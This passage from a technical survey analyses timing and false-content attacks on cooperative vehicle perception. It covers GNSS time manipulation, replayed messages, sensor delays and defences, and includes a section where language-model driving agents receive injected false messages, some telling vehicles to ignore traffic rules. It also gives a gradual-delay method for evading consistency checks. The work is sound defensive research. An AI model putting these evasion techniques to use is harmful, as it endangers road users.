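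They tested this on two commercial receivers and two open-source software receivers. With a correct reference time, the commercial Septentrio receiver rejected replayed signals more than 30 seconds old. When they also manipulated the reference time, it accepted a signal about 150 seconds old and displayed a difference of only 0.061 seconds between the two times. The other commercial receiver, from u-blox, accepted a signal more than two days old.

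The same weakness allowed forgery. An attacker can make tags with keys that Galileo has already published, but a receiver will accept them only if its clock is set to a time before those keys were published. The u-blox receiver authenticated forged signals for four locations around the world and calculated the positions and times that Wang and colleagues had chosen. The software receivers accepted forged signals on two frequencies at once, so comparing the frequencies would not have exposed the attack. The chosen time had to be in the past, because an attacker cannot know keys that Galileo has not yet published.

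In controlled tests at the highest power setting, the forgery succeeded consistently up to 4 m from the receiver and failed from 7 m onwards, although Wang and colleagues expect stronger equipment to reach further. Besides transmitting false satellite signals, the attacker must separately gain access to the receiver's reference time. The results are strong evidence that the time check fails when both conditions are met, but the tests did not measure how easily an attacker could meet them on a moving car.

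A smaller B would not solve the problem, since the two manipulated times differed by far less than a second. It would also require more frequent clock corrections, because a receiver that relies on an internal clock can go without correction for about B divided by the clock's daily error.

Wang and colleagues did not test messages between vehicles, but the age formula predicts the effect. Suppose the vehicle at the junction sets its clock from a receiver that is 150 seconds behind. It would reject the roadside unit's current reports because their timestamps appeared to be in the future. If an attacker replayed reports from 150 seconds earlier, their signatures would be valid and their timestamps correct, and the vehicle could accept them as current. It would then plan around cars that had left the junction more than two minutes before.

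## What timing attacks do to perception, compared with false content

### How little time it takes to misplace a car

Fusion software accepts any pair of measurements whose timestamps lie within the alignment tolerance, so it can combine a lidar scan that has a wrong timestamp with a camera frame from a different moment. A car that moved between the two moments may then appear in the wrong place, appear twice or be missing in the fused picture.

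Researchers score a detector by comparing the boxes it draws around objects with boxes at the objects' true positions. The usual measure is intersection over union, the space that both boxes cover divided by the space that at least one of them covers. A detection counts as correct only if this ratio reaches a threshold, commonly 0.5 or 0.7.

Suppose a box has the right size and direction but sits a distance s too far back along the car's path. For a car of length L, the two boxes share a length of L − s and together cover L + s, so

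overlap = (L − s) / (L + s)

For a 4 m car, the overlap falls to 0.7 when 4 − s = 0.7 × (4 + s), which gives s = 0.71 m. The car approaching the junction at 15 m/s covers that distance in 47 ms. The same calculation for other thresholds and a higher speed gives these limits:

| Overlap threshold | Largest shift for a 4 m car | Time at 15 m/s | Time at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.15 m | 144 ms | 78 ms |
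| 0.5 | 1.33 m | 89 ms | 48 ms |
| 0.7 | 0.71 m | 47 ms | 25 ms |

These times refer only to age that the receiver does not account for. Real boxes also have other errors, which leave less room for a timing error. Slow objects are not much safer, because they are also smaller. For a pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s with a box 0.6 m long, the overlap falls to 0.7 after 71 ms.

The threshold makes the score change abruptly. A box with 46 ms of unnoticed age counts as a correct detection, but at 48 ms it counts as a false detection and the real car counts as missed. That difference would hardly affect a planner, so a collapse in the score doesn't necessarily mean the vehicle can no longer see the car.

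False content gives an attacker more freedom than a timing attack does. The insider in Zhang, Zhang and Mao's experiments shifted cars by up to half a metre, and a 33 ms delay causes a shift of that size for a car moving at 15 m/s. But the insider could shift a car sideways into the victim's lane, whereas a delay can only put a car back where it was earlier. An attacker who can only delay or misdate messages also cannot invent a car, but can make one seem present after it has left or hide one that has just arrived.

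### Late sensors inside one vehicle

The largest measured losses in detection accuracy come from delaying sensors inside a single vehicle. Shahriar and colleagues delayed the camera, the lidar or both by up to five frames in recorded drives, then ran existing detection models on the delayed data. They tested MVXNet on the KITTI recordings and BEVFusion on the nuScenes recordings. They measured accuracy as mean average precision on a scale from 0 to 100, which falls when a detector misses objects or reports false ones.

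| Model and object | No delay | Lidar one frame late |
|---|---|---|
| MVXNet, cars | 84.1 | 9.7 |
| MVXNet, pedestrians | 87.6 | 34.2 |
| MVXNet, cyclists | 73.2 | 32.9 |
| BEVFusion, cars | 88.8 | 30.5 |
| BEVFusion, pedestrians | 88.1 | 57.2 |
| BEVFusion, motorcycles | 75.9 | 46.6 |

One KITTI frame lasts about 100 ms. For nuScenes, "one frame" could mean 50 ms, the interval between lidar scans, or 500 ms, the interval between labelled frames. A car at 15 m/s moves 75 cm in the shorter interval and 7.5 m in the longer one. BEVFusion's smaller drop is therefore not good evidence that it tolerates a given delay better than MVXNet.

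Camera delays did much less harm to detection. They had almost no effect on MVXNet, and a delay of one frame reduced BEVFusion's score for cars by 7.4%. But when both of BEVFusion's sensors were one frame late, its score for cars fell to 9.6, compared with 30.5 when only the lidar was late. The score fell because the boxes were where the cars had been one frame earlier, not because the sensors disagreed, since the camera and lidar data came from the same moment. When only the lidar was late, the current camera image probably corrected some of the error.

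MVXNet's collapse may also result more from old positions than from mismatched sensors. The model evidently takes its positions from the lidar, since delaying the camera makes almost no difference. These experiments therefore measure the effect of undetected old data at least as much as the effect of misalignment.

The pattern was different for tracking, where delaying the camera by three frames (300 ms) cut the tested model's accuracy for cars by 73%. This score penalises missed cars, false detections and cases where the tracker confuses one car with another. A tracker has to recognise the same car from one frame to the next, and the model, MMF-JDT, seems to rely on the camera for this.

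When both sensors were late by the same five frames, tracking accuracy fell by 1.4%. With random delays of up to five frames, which differed between the sensors and put frames out of order, it fell by 60.5%. Equal delays can still do harm. The tracker could follow each car through the recording, but its data were half a second old, and a planner also needs the cars' current positions.

### From wrong pairs to a crash

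Shahriar and colleagues obtained the accuracy figures by adding delays to recorded data. They used a network of four small computers to test whether an attacker could cause such mismatches. Before the false grandmaster began to set the clocks back, the measurements' ages and the true time differences within each pair stayed below the 100 ms tolerance. Both rose sharply during the attack.

In another test on the same network, the lidar data stayed current, but the attacker set the timestamps of eleven messages five seconds ahead. The fusion computer then paired the scans with the wrong camera frames. Its pairing rule matches a scan dated five seconds ahead with a camera frame taken about five seconds later, so fresh data can be badly outdated by the time it is matched.

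In a simulated district of Tokyo, the attacker supplied old lidar scans with new timestamps to a vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system. In one run, the vehicle failed to detect an oncoming truck at an intersection and hit it head-on. In another, it braked hard for a vehicle that had already passed. The old scans also disturbed the vehicle's estimate of its own position, and in one case it drove into the kerb.

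These are individual demonstrations, so they do not show how often such an attack would succeed. The crash shows what old data can do to a driving system, but the attacker also had to forge the lidar's messages, so it does not show that an attacker who can only delay messages could cause a crash.

Shahriar and colleagues did not test a physical vehicle, and their attacker needs access to the vehicle's internal network and detailed knowledge of its sensors. They add that natural variation in network delays could make the attack's timing harder to control precisely.

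They also built a detector that measures how well the camera and lidar data match over three consecutive pairs and flags unusual patterns. When the timing error was constant, it rated a random attacked sample as more suspicious than a random normal one with a probability of 0.97 on KITTI and 0.99 on nuScenes (0.5 is chance). For random errors, the probabilities were 0.92 and 0.88, because some of the randomly shifted data still matched. Such a detector would have little evidence of an attack if both sensors were late by the same amount, since their data would still agree.

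### Does early fusion help?

Finkenzeller and colleagues also delayed the camera or the lidar inside one vehicle, but they compared models that fuse the data at different stages. They assembled four short datasets from KITTI:

- city traffic at about 50 km/h, with a line of cars ahead and oncoming cars in the next lane;
- a long left turn past parked cars at about 30 km/h;
- a highway with a few approaching cars, all at about 100 km/h;
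- a residential street with parked cars, at less than 30 km/h.

The frames were 200 ms apart, so 200 ms was the shortest delay they could test, and the longest was 1,600 ms. They measured recall, the share of real objects that a model finds, with an overlap threshold of 0.5. The table gives averages over the four datasets, calculated from their results:

| Model | Type of fusion | No delay | Camera 200 ms late | Lidar 200 ms late | Lidar 1,600 ms late |
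|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLOCs | late: combines finished detections | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Frustum ConvNet | multi-stage: one sensor filters the other's data | 0.76 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| EPNet | deep: combines extracted features | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| VirConv-L | early: combines raw data | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

The overlap formula predicts most of the losses from late lidar data. Two cars that approach each other at 50 km/h get 5.6 m closer in 200 ms, so the old and new boxes of a 4 m car no longer overlap. Parked cars also fail the overlap test if the software of a vehicle driving straight past them doesn't correct for the vehicle's own movement. At 30 km/h, the vehicle moves 1.7 m in 200 ms, which reduces the overlap to 0.41.

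The models' recall in city traffic also fits this explanation. With a 200 ms lidar delay, CLOCs, Frustum ConvNet and EPNet still detected 20% to 23% of the objects in the city dataset, more than in any other dataset. They were probably detecting the cars ahead, because those cars stayed at roughly the same distance from the test vehicle.

Longer delays did not always make the results worse. With EPNet on the highway, recall fell to 0.55 when the camera was 400 ms late but recovered to 0.79 at 1,600 ms. Finkenzeller and colleagues attribute such recoveries to a second vehicle reaching the spot where the first had been. The two sensors then show different vehicles in the same place, and because the models do not use earlier frames, they treat the two vehicles as one, which is scored as a success. The researchers had also expected scenes with more movement to suffer more, but their data did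 not clearly show this.

They conclude that early fusion is probably more robust, because a model with access to all the raw data can use one sensor to make up for the other. VirConv-L still found 74% of the objects in city traffic when its lidar scan was 1.6 seconds old. In that time, an oncoming car would come 44 m closer.

However, the evidence for a general rule is weak because VirConv-L was the only early-fusion model they tested. Shahriar and colleagues also describe MVXNet as an early-fusion model, and a lidar delay half as long, 100 ms, cut its score for cars by 88.5%. The two experiments used different recordings and different scores, one of which, recall, ignores false detections, but these differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

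Part of the disagreement may be about labels. MVXNet combines lidar data with features that a network has already extracted from the camera image. By Finkenzeller and colleagues' definitions, that could make it a deep-fusion model like EPNet, which also failed when the lidar was late but tolerated a late camera. They acknowledge that the boundaries between the categories are blurred. VirConv-L's robustness may also come from its particular design, because it adds three-dimensional points estimated partly from the camera image. Those points could supply current positions when the lidar scan is old.

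Both sets of results are consistent with the simpler rule that a model performs worse when the sensor it depends on for positions is late. The stage at which the model fuses the data may matter less.

The finding also does not apply directly to messages between vehicles, where "early fusion" means sharing raw data with other participants. *CoST* (2025) reports that the accuracy of both early and late fusion fell notably in tests with transmission delays of up to 500 ms on V2V4Real, a set of recordings from real vehicles.

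### Delays between vehicles

A late message from another vehicle is less disruptive than late data from the receiver's own sensors. Those sensors are still current, so only part of the fused picture is old. The receiver can also use the sender's position at capture to place the shared data correctly on its own map. Yazgan, Abouelazm and Zöllner (2026) explain in *Temporal Residual Bottleneck for Robust Asynchronous Collaborative Perception* that this correction works well for the static parts of a scene but leaves independently moving objects at their old positions. A parked car reported half a second late therefore still appears in the right place, unlike in the single-vehicle experiments.

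Some methods already compensate for objects that move while a message is delayed. SyncNet (Lei, Ren and colleagues, 2022) predicts a sender's current features from a series of older ones. CoBEVFlow (Wei and colleagues, 2023) estimates how features move across a map of the scene and shifts them accordingly. Han and colleagues point out that both methods usually assume that timestamps from different vehicles are directly comparable.

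Their own system, which does not assume this, estimates the differences between the vehicles' clocks. It works out how old each feature will be at fusion, adjusts the feature for that age, and then gives less weight to features that are old, poorly synchronised or redundant.

They tested it on V2X-Sim, a simulated dataset with up to six participants and ten frames per second. Each neighbour's clock started up to 500 ms wrong, and the system estimated the error from ten message exchanges. With a base delay of 200 ms, to which remaining clock errors and transmission added more, the methods achieved these scores:

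| Method | Mean average precision, overlap 0.5 | Mean average precision, overlap 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | 53.6 | 36.5 |
| CoBEVFlow | 49.7 | 33.8 |
| SyncNet | 48.6 | 31.5 |

When they raised the base delay to 500 ms, their own system's scores fell to about 46 and 30. Accuracy fell much further at 700 ms, especially with the stricter threshold. With four participants instead of six, at the original 200 ms delay, the system scored 46.8 and 30.3. Adding 300 ms of delay therefore reduced accuracy about as much as removing two participants.

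This is far milder than the collapse inside one vehicle, but the experiments measure different things. Han and colleagues' system has an estimate of each feature's age and compensates for it, and they trained a separate model for each delay. An attacker might impose a delay that the system has neither measured nor been trained on. Since every test included a delay, the results also do not show how much accuracy was lost in the first 200 ms.

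Compensation moves old features to new positions, so it cannot add an object that the sender had not seen when it took the measurement. Han and colleagues note that after half a second, a car may have driven behind an obstacle or come out from behind one.

In *CoAnchor*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared delayed sharing with no sharing on real recordings from V2V4Real. All the shared messages were 100 ms old. To compensate for the delay, they used TraF-Align, an existing method that follows objects along their paths. In some tests they first applied CoAlign, which tries to correct errors in the vehicles' relative positions.

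| Configuration | Average precision, overlap 0.5 | Average precision, overlap 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| One vehicle alone | 62.19 | 40.55 |
| Sharing with delay compensation | 78.76 | 50.80 |
| The same, with position correction added | 73.16 | 43.86 |
| The same, with errors added to the vehicles' positions | 60.68 | 37.39 |

With accurate positions, messages that were 100 ms old still made detection much better. With position errors of around 0.6 m and 0.6°, the vehicle would have done better to ignore them. The position correction made detection worse even when there was no position error to correct, because a few wrongly matched objects could distort the whole result. With the same position errors and a 200 ms delay, Li and colleagues' own system, which checks whether matched objects still agree now, scored 67.04 at the lower threshold, better than one vehicle alone.

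A wrong timestamp can cause position errors as well as timing errors. If a receiver uses the timestamp to look up where the sender was, the error displaces everything a moving sender reports, including parked cars. For a sender driving at 15 m/s, a 40 ms timestamp error produces a position error of 0.6 m.

All these studies concern ordinary delays that the receiver can at least estimate, not falsified timestamps. In Yazgan and colleagues' system, for example, the receiver uses the timestamp to estimate a feature's age, which determines the correction. The late and misdated report at the junction left the approaching car 6 m out of place even after such a correction, so the overlap was zero. The losses measured between vehicles are therefore a poor guide to what a misdated message could do.

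### Delay and false content in one system

Most studies test either timing attacks or false content, which makes it hard to compare the damage they do. Gao and colleagues tested both in the same system. In each vehicle, a language model describes the scene and the vehicle's intentions in words, sends this text to the other vehicles instead of sensor data or object lists, and uses their messages to decide how to drive.

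They ran 32 critical scenarios in the driving simulator CARLA, each with four connected vehicles. The driving score is the share of the route that a vehicle completes, multiplied by a factor that starts at 1 and shrinks with every violation. Hitting a pedestrian multiplies the factor by 0.5, and hitting another vehicle multiplies it by 0.6. These are the results without a defence, with the score as a percentage and collisions per kilometre:

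| Condition | Driving score | Route completed | Pedestrian collisions | Vehicle collisions | Collisions with fixed objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing, no attack | 55.94 | 72.07% | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| No sharing | 34.72 | 55.71% | 0.65 | 1.04 | 0.75 |
| Messages lost | 39.60 | 58.02% | 0.88 | 1.49 | 0.48 |
| Messages delayed or replayed | 42.30 | 58.08% | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| False content | 30.31 | 42.63% | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.41 |

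Delayed and replayed messages removed almost two thirds of the benefit of sharing, but the vehicles still drove better than they did without any messages. False content made them drive worse than they did without messages. On this evidence, a vehicle unsure how old its messages are might still gain by using them, but it should ignore false ones.

Vehicles that received false content had lower combined scores than vehicles that received delayed or replayed messages, mainly because they completed much less of their routes. Per kilometre, they had slightly fewer collisions of every kind.

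The old messages may also have helped for reasons other than their content. In a separate test, Gao and colleagues gave vehicles without shared messages 4,096 meaningless characters to read. The vehicles' driving score rose from 34.72 to 40.02, only 2.3 points below the score with delayed and replayed messages. Gao and colleagues suspect that longer input lets a language model do more computation, whatever the text means.

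The same effect may explain why a stronger attack sometimes did less damage. When the attacker also spread false content under three invented identities, the driving score rose from 30.31 to 35.13, and with ten it rose to 37.78. A conventional perception system would not benefit from extra text, so the finding that old messages are better than none may not apply to it, although Li and colleagues' results support the same conclusion for short delays and accurate positions.

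### A defence that recovers less from delay

Gao and colleagues' defence, also based on language models, has three parts. The first, a "firewall", scans messages for harmful or malicious text. The second compares each message with the receiving vehicle's own camera image. The third compares messages from different vehicles and checks each sender's latest message against its previous ones. The defence combines the ratings from all three parts and excludes senders that seem untrustworthy.

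The table shows how well the defence worked. F1 is a detection score that reaches 100 only if the defence flags every compromised sender and no honest ones.

| Attack | Driving score without defence | Driving score with defence | Detection F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages delayed or replayed | 42.30 | 46.26 | 33.43 |
| False content | 30.31 | 51.27 | 62.25 |

The defence recovered 82% of the loss from false content but only 29% of the loss from delay and replay. With the defence running, delay and replay became more damaging than false content. A difference of a few points over 32 scenarios could be partly due to chance, but the gap in detection is large.

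An old message contains nothing suspicious, since an honest vehicle generated it from a real scene. With the firewall alone, the F1 score for delay and replay was 14.72, and the driving score was 41.00, slightly lower than with no defence. Adding the comparison with the camera image raised the F1 score to 28.61 and the driving score to 45.19. The comparison between messages accounted for the rest of the improvement.

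Gao and colleagues attribute the poor detection partly to language models' limited ability to reason about time. But the defence also judged messages by their content and consistency, without using a clock to compute their age. The paper recommends two simple checks, verifying timestamps and tracking sequence numbers, but its experiments include neither. The F1 score of 33 therefore shows how hard it is to recognise an old message from its content, and does not measure detection with a trustworthy timestamp.

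The comparison is also limited because each attack has only one overall result, so it is unknown how the damage grows with the length of the delay or the degree of falsification. Gao and colleagues also did not match the attacks in strength. Some false messages moved objects 50 m north and 30 m west, a displacement of 58 m, which a car at 15 m/s would need almost four seconds to cover. Others invented emergencies or told vehicles to ignore traffic rules, which no delay can do. A longer delay or subtler false content could have changed the ranking.

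The simulator also paused until every model had responded, so slow processing had no effect on the driving. It therefore could not have shown the kind of harm caused by Wang and colleagues' attack, in which an insider alters features to slow down the victim's perception. The pause also hid the delay from the defence itself, which took about a second per check with the language model GPT-4.1. On a real road, the car approaching the junction would travel 15 m in that time.

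All the language models date from 2025 or earlier. Against false content from several invented identities, the defence's F1 score depended heavily on the model, ranging from 6.85 with GPT-4.1-nano to 74.65 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gao and colleagues did not repeat this comparison for delay and replay, so it is unclear whether a more capable model would also recognise old messages better.

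## Which checks protect which property

### What the standards require

Two European standards apply to a collective perception message. ETSI's *Collective Perception Service* defines the message itself. ETSI's *Security header and certificate formats* (2026) defines the signed envelope around it by selecting options from IEEE 1609.2, a security standard for vehicle radio. IEEE, the engineering association that publishes it, lists the 2025 edition as an approved draft. The two ETSI documents set these rules:

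| Item | Rule for collective perception messages |
|---|---|
| Signature | mandatory |
| Check that the certificate permits this type of message | mandatory; the receiver discards the message if the check fails |
| Generation time in the signed header | mandatory |
| Expiry time in the signed header | neither required nor forbidden |
| Reference time, and a measurement time for each object | mandatory |
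| Lifetime in the network | at most 1,000 ms with the European vehicle network protocol |
| Check that the received information is valid | optional |
| Age limit to suit the traffic situation | left to the application |

The permission check shows only that a certificate's holder may send collective perception messages. It doesn't show what the holder can see, because the permissions field for these messages currently contains only a version number.

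ETSI forbids an expiry time in vehicles' regular status broadcasts and in hazard warnings. Its generic rules, which cover collective perception, neither require nor forbid one. An expiry time would let the sender limit how long a message stays usable, but the receiver would have to check it against its own clock, so a vehicle with a slow clock would keep accepting expired messages.

IEEE lists replay, eavesdropping, spoofing and alteration as attacks that 1609.2 should protect against. ETSI refers to that standard for the criteria that make signed data valid and adds no replay rule of its own.

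A message contains both a generation time and measurement times, and an age check can give different results depending on which it uses. Suppose the roadside unit at the junction is overloaded, takes 400 ms to detect the car and signs the report immediately afterwards, and the vehicle's age limit is 300 ms at fusion, or 280 ms on arrival. When the report arrives, its generation time is only about 28 ms old, but the measurement is 428 ms old. The vehicle accepts the report if it applies the limit to the generation time, but rejects it if it applies the limit to the measurement time. If the unit reads both times from the same clock, comparing them would not reveal that the clock is wrong.

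The standards also limit what receivers can do about an insider. ETSI provides for revoking the certificates of issuing authorities, but not those that vehicles use to sign messages. A vehicle caught sending false data can therefore keep producing valid signatures until its certificate expires, and each receiver has to decide for itself whether to ignore its messages.

### Checks on content

A signature requires a certificate that the receiver trusts, so it stops an outsider from changing anything in the message, including the timestamp. An insider has such a certificate, so a false report from an insider still passes. To catch insiders, researchers compare a message's contents with other evidence, usually the receiver's own view.

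Hu, Tao and colleagues, in *CP-Guard*, test senders in groups. The receiver first uses its own sensor data to draw a map of the vehicles, road and buildings around it. It then splits the senders into two groups, fuses each group's neural features with its own and draws a map from each result. The score for a group is

agreement = Σ w · p(own) · p(fused) / Σ w · [p(own) + p(fused)]

where p is the probability that a map cell belongs to a certain class, such as "vehicle". The sums run over all cells and classes, and the weight w gives rare classes more influence. Hu and colleagues call this score a "loss", but it rises with agreement. It is 0 for maps with nothing in common and 0.5 for identical maps without any uncertainty.

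If the score is above a threshold, 0.08 in the paper's tests, the receiver accepts the whole group. Otherwise it splits the group and repeats the test. (The published pseudocode reverses the comparison when only one sender is left, which looks like a mistake.) If one of eight senders is sending false data, the receiver needs six fusions to find it, compared with eight if it tested every sender separately. Group testing saves no fusions at a junction with three participants.

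For vehicles, the overlap between the receiver's map and the true one was 47% without sharing and 56% with honest sharing. The most harmful attack reduced it to 23%, and CP-Guard restored it to 53%.

This kind of check has trouble separating false reports from genuine news, because both can disagree with the receiver's own view. At the junction, the vehicle's own map shows no car behind the building, whether the car reported by the unit exists or not. Loosening the threshold so that the check stops rejecting the most useful reports also lets false ones through.

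*GCP* (Tao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces an attack that exploits this. A malicious sender works out which areas the victim sees poorly and concentrates its false data there. The test used simulated traffic with six participants, two of them malicious, and a quarter of all messages were false. The table gives average precision at an overlap threshold of 0.5. For comparison, the score was 80.5 with honest sharing and 64.1 for the receiver alone.

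| Defence | Conventional attack | Attack on poorly seen areas |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.7 | 54.8 |
| Vote among senders | 71.2 | 70.4 |
| CP-Guard | 76.5 | 67.2 |
| GCP | 77.5 | 76.6 |

CP-Guard kept only about three points of the benefit of sharing under the attack on poorly seen areas. The vote merges the objects reported by each participant and keeps those on which enough participants agree. The location of the false data hardly affects the vote, but its score is well below that of honest sharing under both attacks, probably because it also discards real objects that only one participant can see, such as the car behind the building. Zhang and colleagues' comparison of maps has a related limit, since it needs at least one honest participant with a view of the area. ETSI's standard mentions the same idea in general terms, that enough independent honest sources may make it possible to identify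 manipulated data.

GCP improves on both methods by giving less weight to a disagreement where the receiver has little confidence in its own detections, so a sender is not automatically suspect for reporting on hidden areas. It also examines how objects in those areas have moved over the last few frames. Both parts are needed, since against the attack on poorly seen areas the first alone scored 69.2 and the second alone 66.0, compared with 76.6 together.

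GCP has a much smaller advantage over earlier defences against conventional attacks, scoring less than one point higher than the best earlier defence. It also lowers the score from 80.5 to 78.4 when there is no attack.

GCP excludes senders using a statistical procedure that limits the expected share of false accusations among all accusations. With this limit set at 36%, Tao and colleagues detected every attack in a sample of 389 messages from one scene. The guarantee would therefore allow more than a third of the excluded senders to be honest. At a junction with a single roadside unit, a false accusation against that unit would deprive the vehicle of its only view behind the building.

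### Checks on timing

An age window rejects messages whose timestamps are older than a set limit, which catches replays of old recordings and long delays. It works only if nobody can edit the timestamp and the sender's and receiver's clocks agree. It does not catch delays shorter than the limit or messages with wrong timestamps that fall inside the window.

How strict the limit should be depends on what the receiver does with old data. A vehicle that treats every report as current can afford only 47 ms before a 4 m car at 15 m/s fails the 0.7 overlap test, which is less than the normal delay at the junction. If the vehicle moves the car forward at constant speed, only a change of speed causes an error. With braking at a, the error after time t is ½at², so the limit for a shift of 0.71 m is

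t = √(2 × 0.71 / a)

This gives about 600 ms for a car braking at 4 m/s² and 420 ms at 8 m/s². The vehicle can therefore tolerate reports roughly ten times as old if it knows their age. These figures leave no room for other errors, so a practical limit would be lower, such as the 300 ms at fusion used in the examples here.

**Sequence numbers** let a receiver detect repeated and reordered messages without a clock, provided it remembers earlier messages from the same sender. They don't detect a uniform delay, or a replay to a vehicle that has just arrived and has no earlier messages to compare.

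The header of a collective perception message contains a protocol version, a message type and the sender's identifier, but no counter. A receiver could instead use the reference time and reject any message that is not newer than the last message. This rule alone would discard genuine data when a report is split across messages, because ETSI requires all the parts to have the same reference time. The receiver therefore also has to keep track of the parts.

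Under privacy rules, many vehicles regularly change their identifiers so that nobody can follow them. After a change, they must give every object a new number and report it as newly detected. The receiver then has no history for the sender and has to build one again.

Participants that communicate over an internet connection can agree to use other protection, such as TLS or IPsec, instead of the European signature scheme. Those protocols have counters, but they protect connections between specific partners and do not suit broadcasts to all passing traffic.

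Challenge and response lets a vehicle limit a report's age without relying on anyone's timestamp. The vehicle sends the roadside unit a challenge, which is a previously unused random number. The unit takes a new measurement, adds the number to its report and signs both. Since nobody could have known the number in advance, the unit must have signed the report after the vehicle sent the challenge. If the unit follows the protocol, it also took the measurement after the challenge was sent.

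The vehicle measures the elapsed time on its own clock, which must run at about the right rate but need not show the right time. At the junction, the challenge might take 28 ms to reach the unit. The next lidar scan follows within 100 ms, detection takes 52 ms and the reply takes another 28 ms. Without an attack, the reply therefore arrives roughly 110 to 210 ms after the vehicle sends the challenge. If the vehicle accepts replies for 210 ms, no accepted measurement is older than that on arrival, even if both clocks are an hour wrong. The vehicle always rejects a report that an attacker holds for 400 ms, but it may still accept a quick reply held for 100 ms.

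An insider can defeat this check by attaching the number to an old measurement. The larger obstacle is that the unit must reply to each vehicle separately instead of broadcasting one report to all of them. With 100 vehicles that each want ten reports per second, it would have to sign 1,000 replies per second. It could instead list all the challenges in one broadcast, but at 8 bytes each they would add 800 bytes to every report. ETSI lists no signed-header field for such challenges, although the format can be extended.

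As a compromise with less overhead, the vehicle can challenge the unit only occasionally and use the unit's timestamps in between. The vehicle would then notice a large clock error only at the next challenge.

**Round-trip limits** protect the clock, and therefore the age window that depends on it. A vehicle that rejects slow time exchanges limits its clock error to half the longest round trip it accepts. Narula and Humphreys's stricter conditions allow a tighter limit. The vehicle must be able to trust the time server and its own oscillator. The roadside unit needs the same protection, because a correct clock in the vehicle does not correct a wrong one in the roadside unit.

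**Packet deadlines.** A receiver can also raise an alarm when a packet takes longer than expected. T-Pack, a method for networked real-time control systems, compares each packet's end-to-end transmission time with an expected value. This works best where traffic follows a fixed schedule, as between the sensors and computers of one vehicle. The measured time depends on both the sender's and receiver's clocks, so a clock error that offsets the delay can hide it here too.

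Without a common clock, the receiver can only check the intervals between arrivals. If an attacker suddenly starts holding every report for 400 ms, the receiver notices one long gap. After that, the reports arrive every 100 ms again, each 400 ms late.

A gap in the messages between vehicles is weak evidence that one is missing. The rules for collective perception let a sender leave out objects that have not changed enough, so a scheduled sending time can pass without any message. ETSI lets a sender announce its expected message rate but does not require it.

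**Misalignment in the data.** AION (Shahriar et al.) detects mismatched camera and lidar data inside one vehicle without trusted clocks or timestamps. It detects delays only if they differ between the two sensors. In the paper's tests, it ranked an attacked sample above a normal one with a probability of 0.88 to 0.99.

Such a score does not show how a detector would perform in traffic. A detector that runs ten times per second with a 1% false alarm rate raises a false alarm every ten seconds on average. The detector would have to combine evidence over several seconds before a vehicle could safely stop using a sensor.

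AION's results also don't directly show whether its approach would work for messages between vehicles. The camera and lidar on one car cover largely the same scene, whereas a roadside unit is useful because it covers a different one. The approach could work only where the two views overlap.

### Would consistency over time expose a late stream?

GCP checks the content of a message against earlier frames. It traces the outline of each object that the receiver cannot confirm on its own back through those frames, five by default. A neural network trained on normal traffic then compresses and reconstructs the object's path. The network reconstructs strange motion less accurately than ordinary motion, so a large reconstruction error counts against the sender. An object with no match in earlier frames also counts against the sender.

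Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Query Transferable Pretend Benign Attacks with Amortized Online Generation for Cooperative Perception*, propose a defence called STTrust that goes further and keeps a record for each sender. It works in three steps:

1. It compares the sender's features with the receiver's own and counts a clear contradiction as strong evidence against the sender.
2. It compares the areas where the sender now reports objects with those in the sender's previous message, after correcting for the movement of the receiver and of the objects. An overlap of at least 0.45 is good, and 0.30 or less is strong evidence against the sender.
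3. It updates a trust score. A new sender needs five good messages in a row before the receiver uses its data. Ten strongly suspicious messages in a row put it on a permanent blacklist.

The attacks in the STTrust tests resemble the one on poorly seen areas. On one simulated dataset, such an attack reduced average precision from 0.91 to 0.53, and STTrust raised it to 0.88. The best possible result after excluding the attacker was 0.89. On another simulated dataset, STTrust recovered about 78% of the possible improvement.

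It recovered 100% on V2V4Real, which was recorded from real vehicles, but a defence that rejected every message would have scored the same. Only two vehicles took part, so excluding the attacker left the receiver with just its own sensors. In that test, the receiver was slightly more accurate alone (0.55) than with honest sharing (0.53).

Neither defence has been tested against timing attacks. GCP's threat model explicitly assumes that the attacker follows the protocol's timing and adds no delay or jitter. The attacks tested on STTrust change only the features in its messages and leave the capture timestamp unaltered.

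If an attacker delays every report from the roadside unit by 400 ms, and the vehicle either ignores timestamps or has a clock that is wrong by the same amount, the car still moves 1.5 m between reports. GCP's network receives the corners of the car's outline in successive frames, which are the same as they would be without the delay. STTrust compares each message with the previous one, which is equally late. The temporal consistency checks in both defences would therefore not detect the delay.

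The checks might detect the start of a hold, because a sudden hold interrupts the stream for 400 ms. If STTrust detects the interruption, it discards the next message because there is nothing recent to compare the message with, but it does not reduce the sender's trust score. The attacker loses one message and can then continue.

An attacker can avoid even this gap by increasing the delay gradually. If each report is delayed 10 ms more than the previous one, the reports arrive every 110 ms and the delay reaches 400 ms after 40 reports. The car appears to cover 1.5 m in 110 ms, or 13.6 m/s, while the reports give its speed as 15 m/s. A receiver could check for this 9% discrepancy. With steps of 1 ms, the discrepancy falls to 1%, which is hard to distinguish from measurement error, and the delay takes about 40 seconds to reach 400 ms. Tao and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness for content,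 where a "slow-drift" attack with plausible long-term motion might evade GCP.

The comparison with the receiver's own view has a better chance. Suppose the vehicle and the roadside unit can both see another car, which is travelling at 10 m/s. If the unit's report is 400 ms late, the two detections of this car are 4 m apart. The vehicle can even estimate the delay:

unnoticed delay = distance between the two detections / speed of the object

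If the positions are accurate to half a metre, the estimate is accurate to about 50 ms. A moving object that both can see therefore works as a shared clock. The estimate also applies to the hidden car, because it is in the same report as the visible one. This method doesn't work with parked cars or on an empty road.

GCP and STTrust do not make this calculation, so they would treat the 4 m gap as evidence that the sender is lying. But the sender is honest, and the attacker has no key and is only interfering with the channel. If the late reports failed STTrust's first step, ten of them would be enough to blacklist the unit. At ten reports per second, that would take one second. The vehicle would then keep ignoring a unit that works correctly, even after the attacker stopped interfering. A defence that records trust in each sender therefore needs to rule out a timing fault before it lowers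 that trust.

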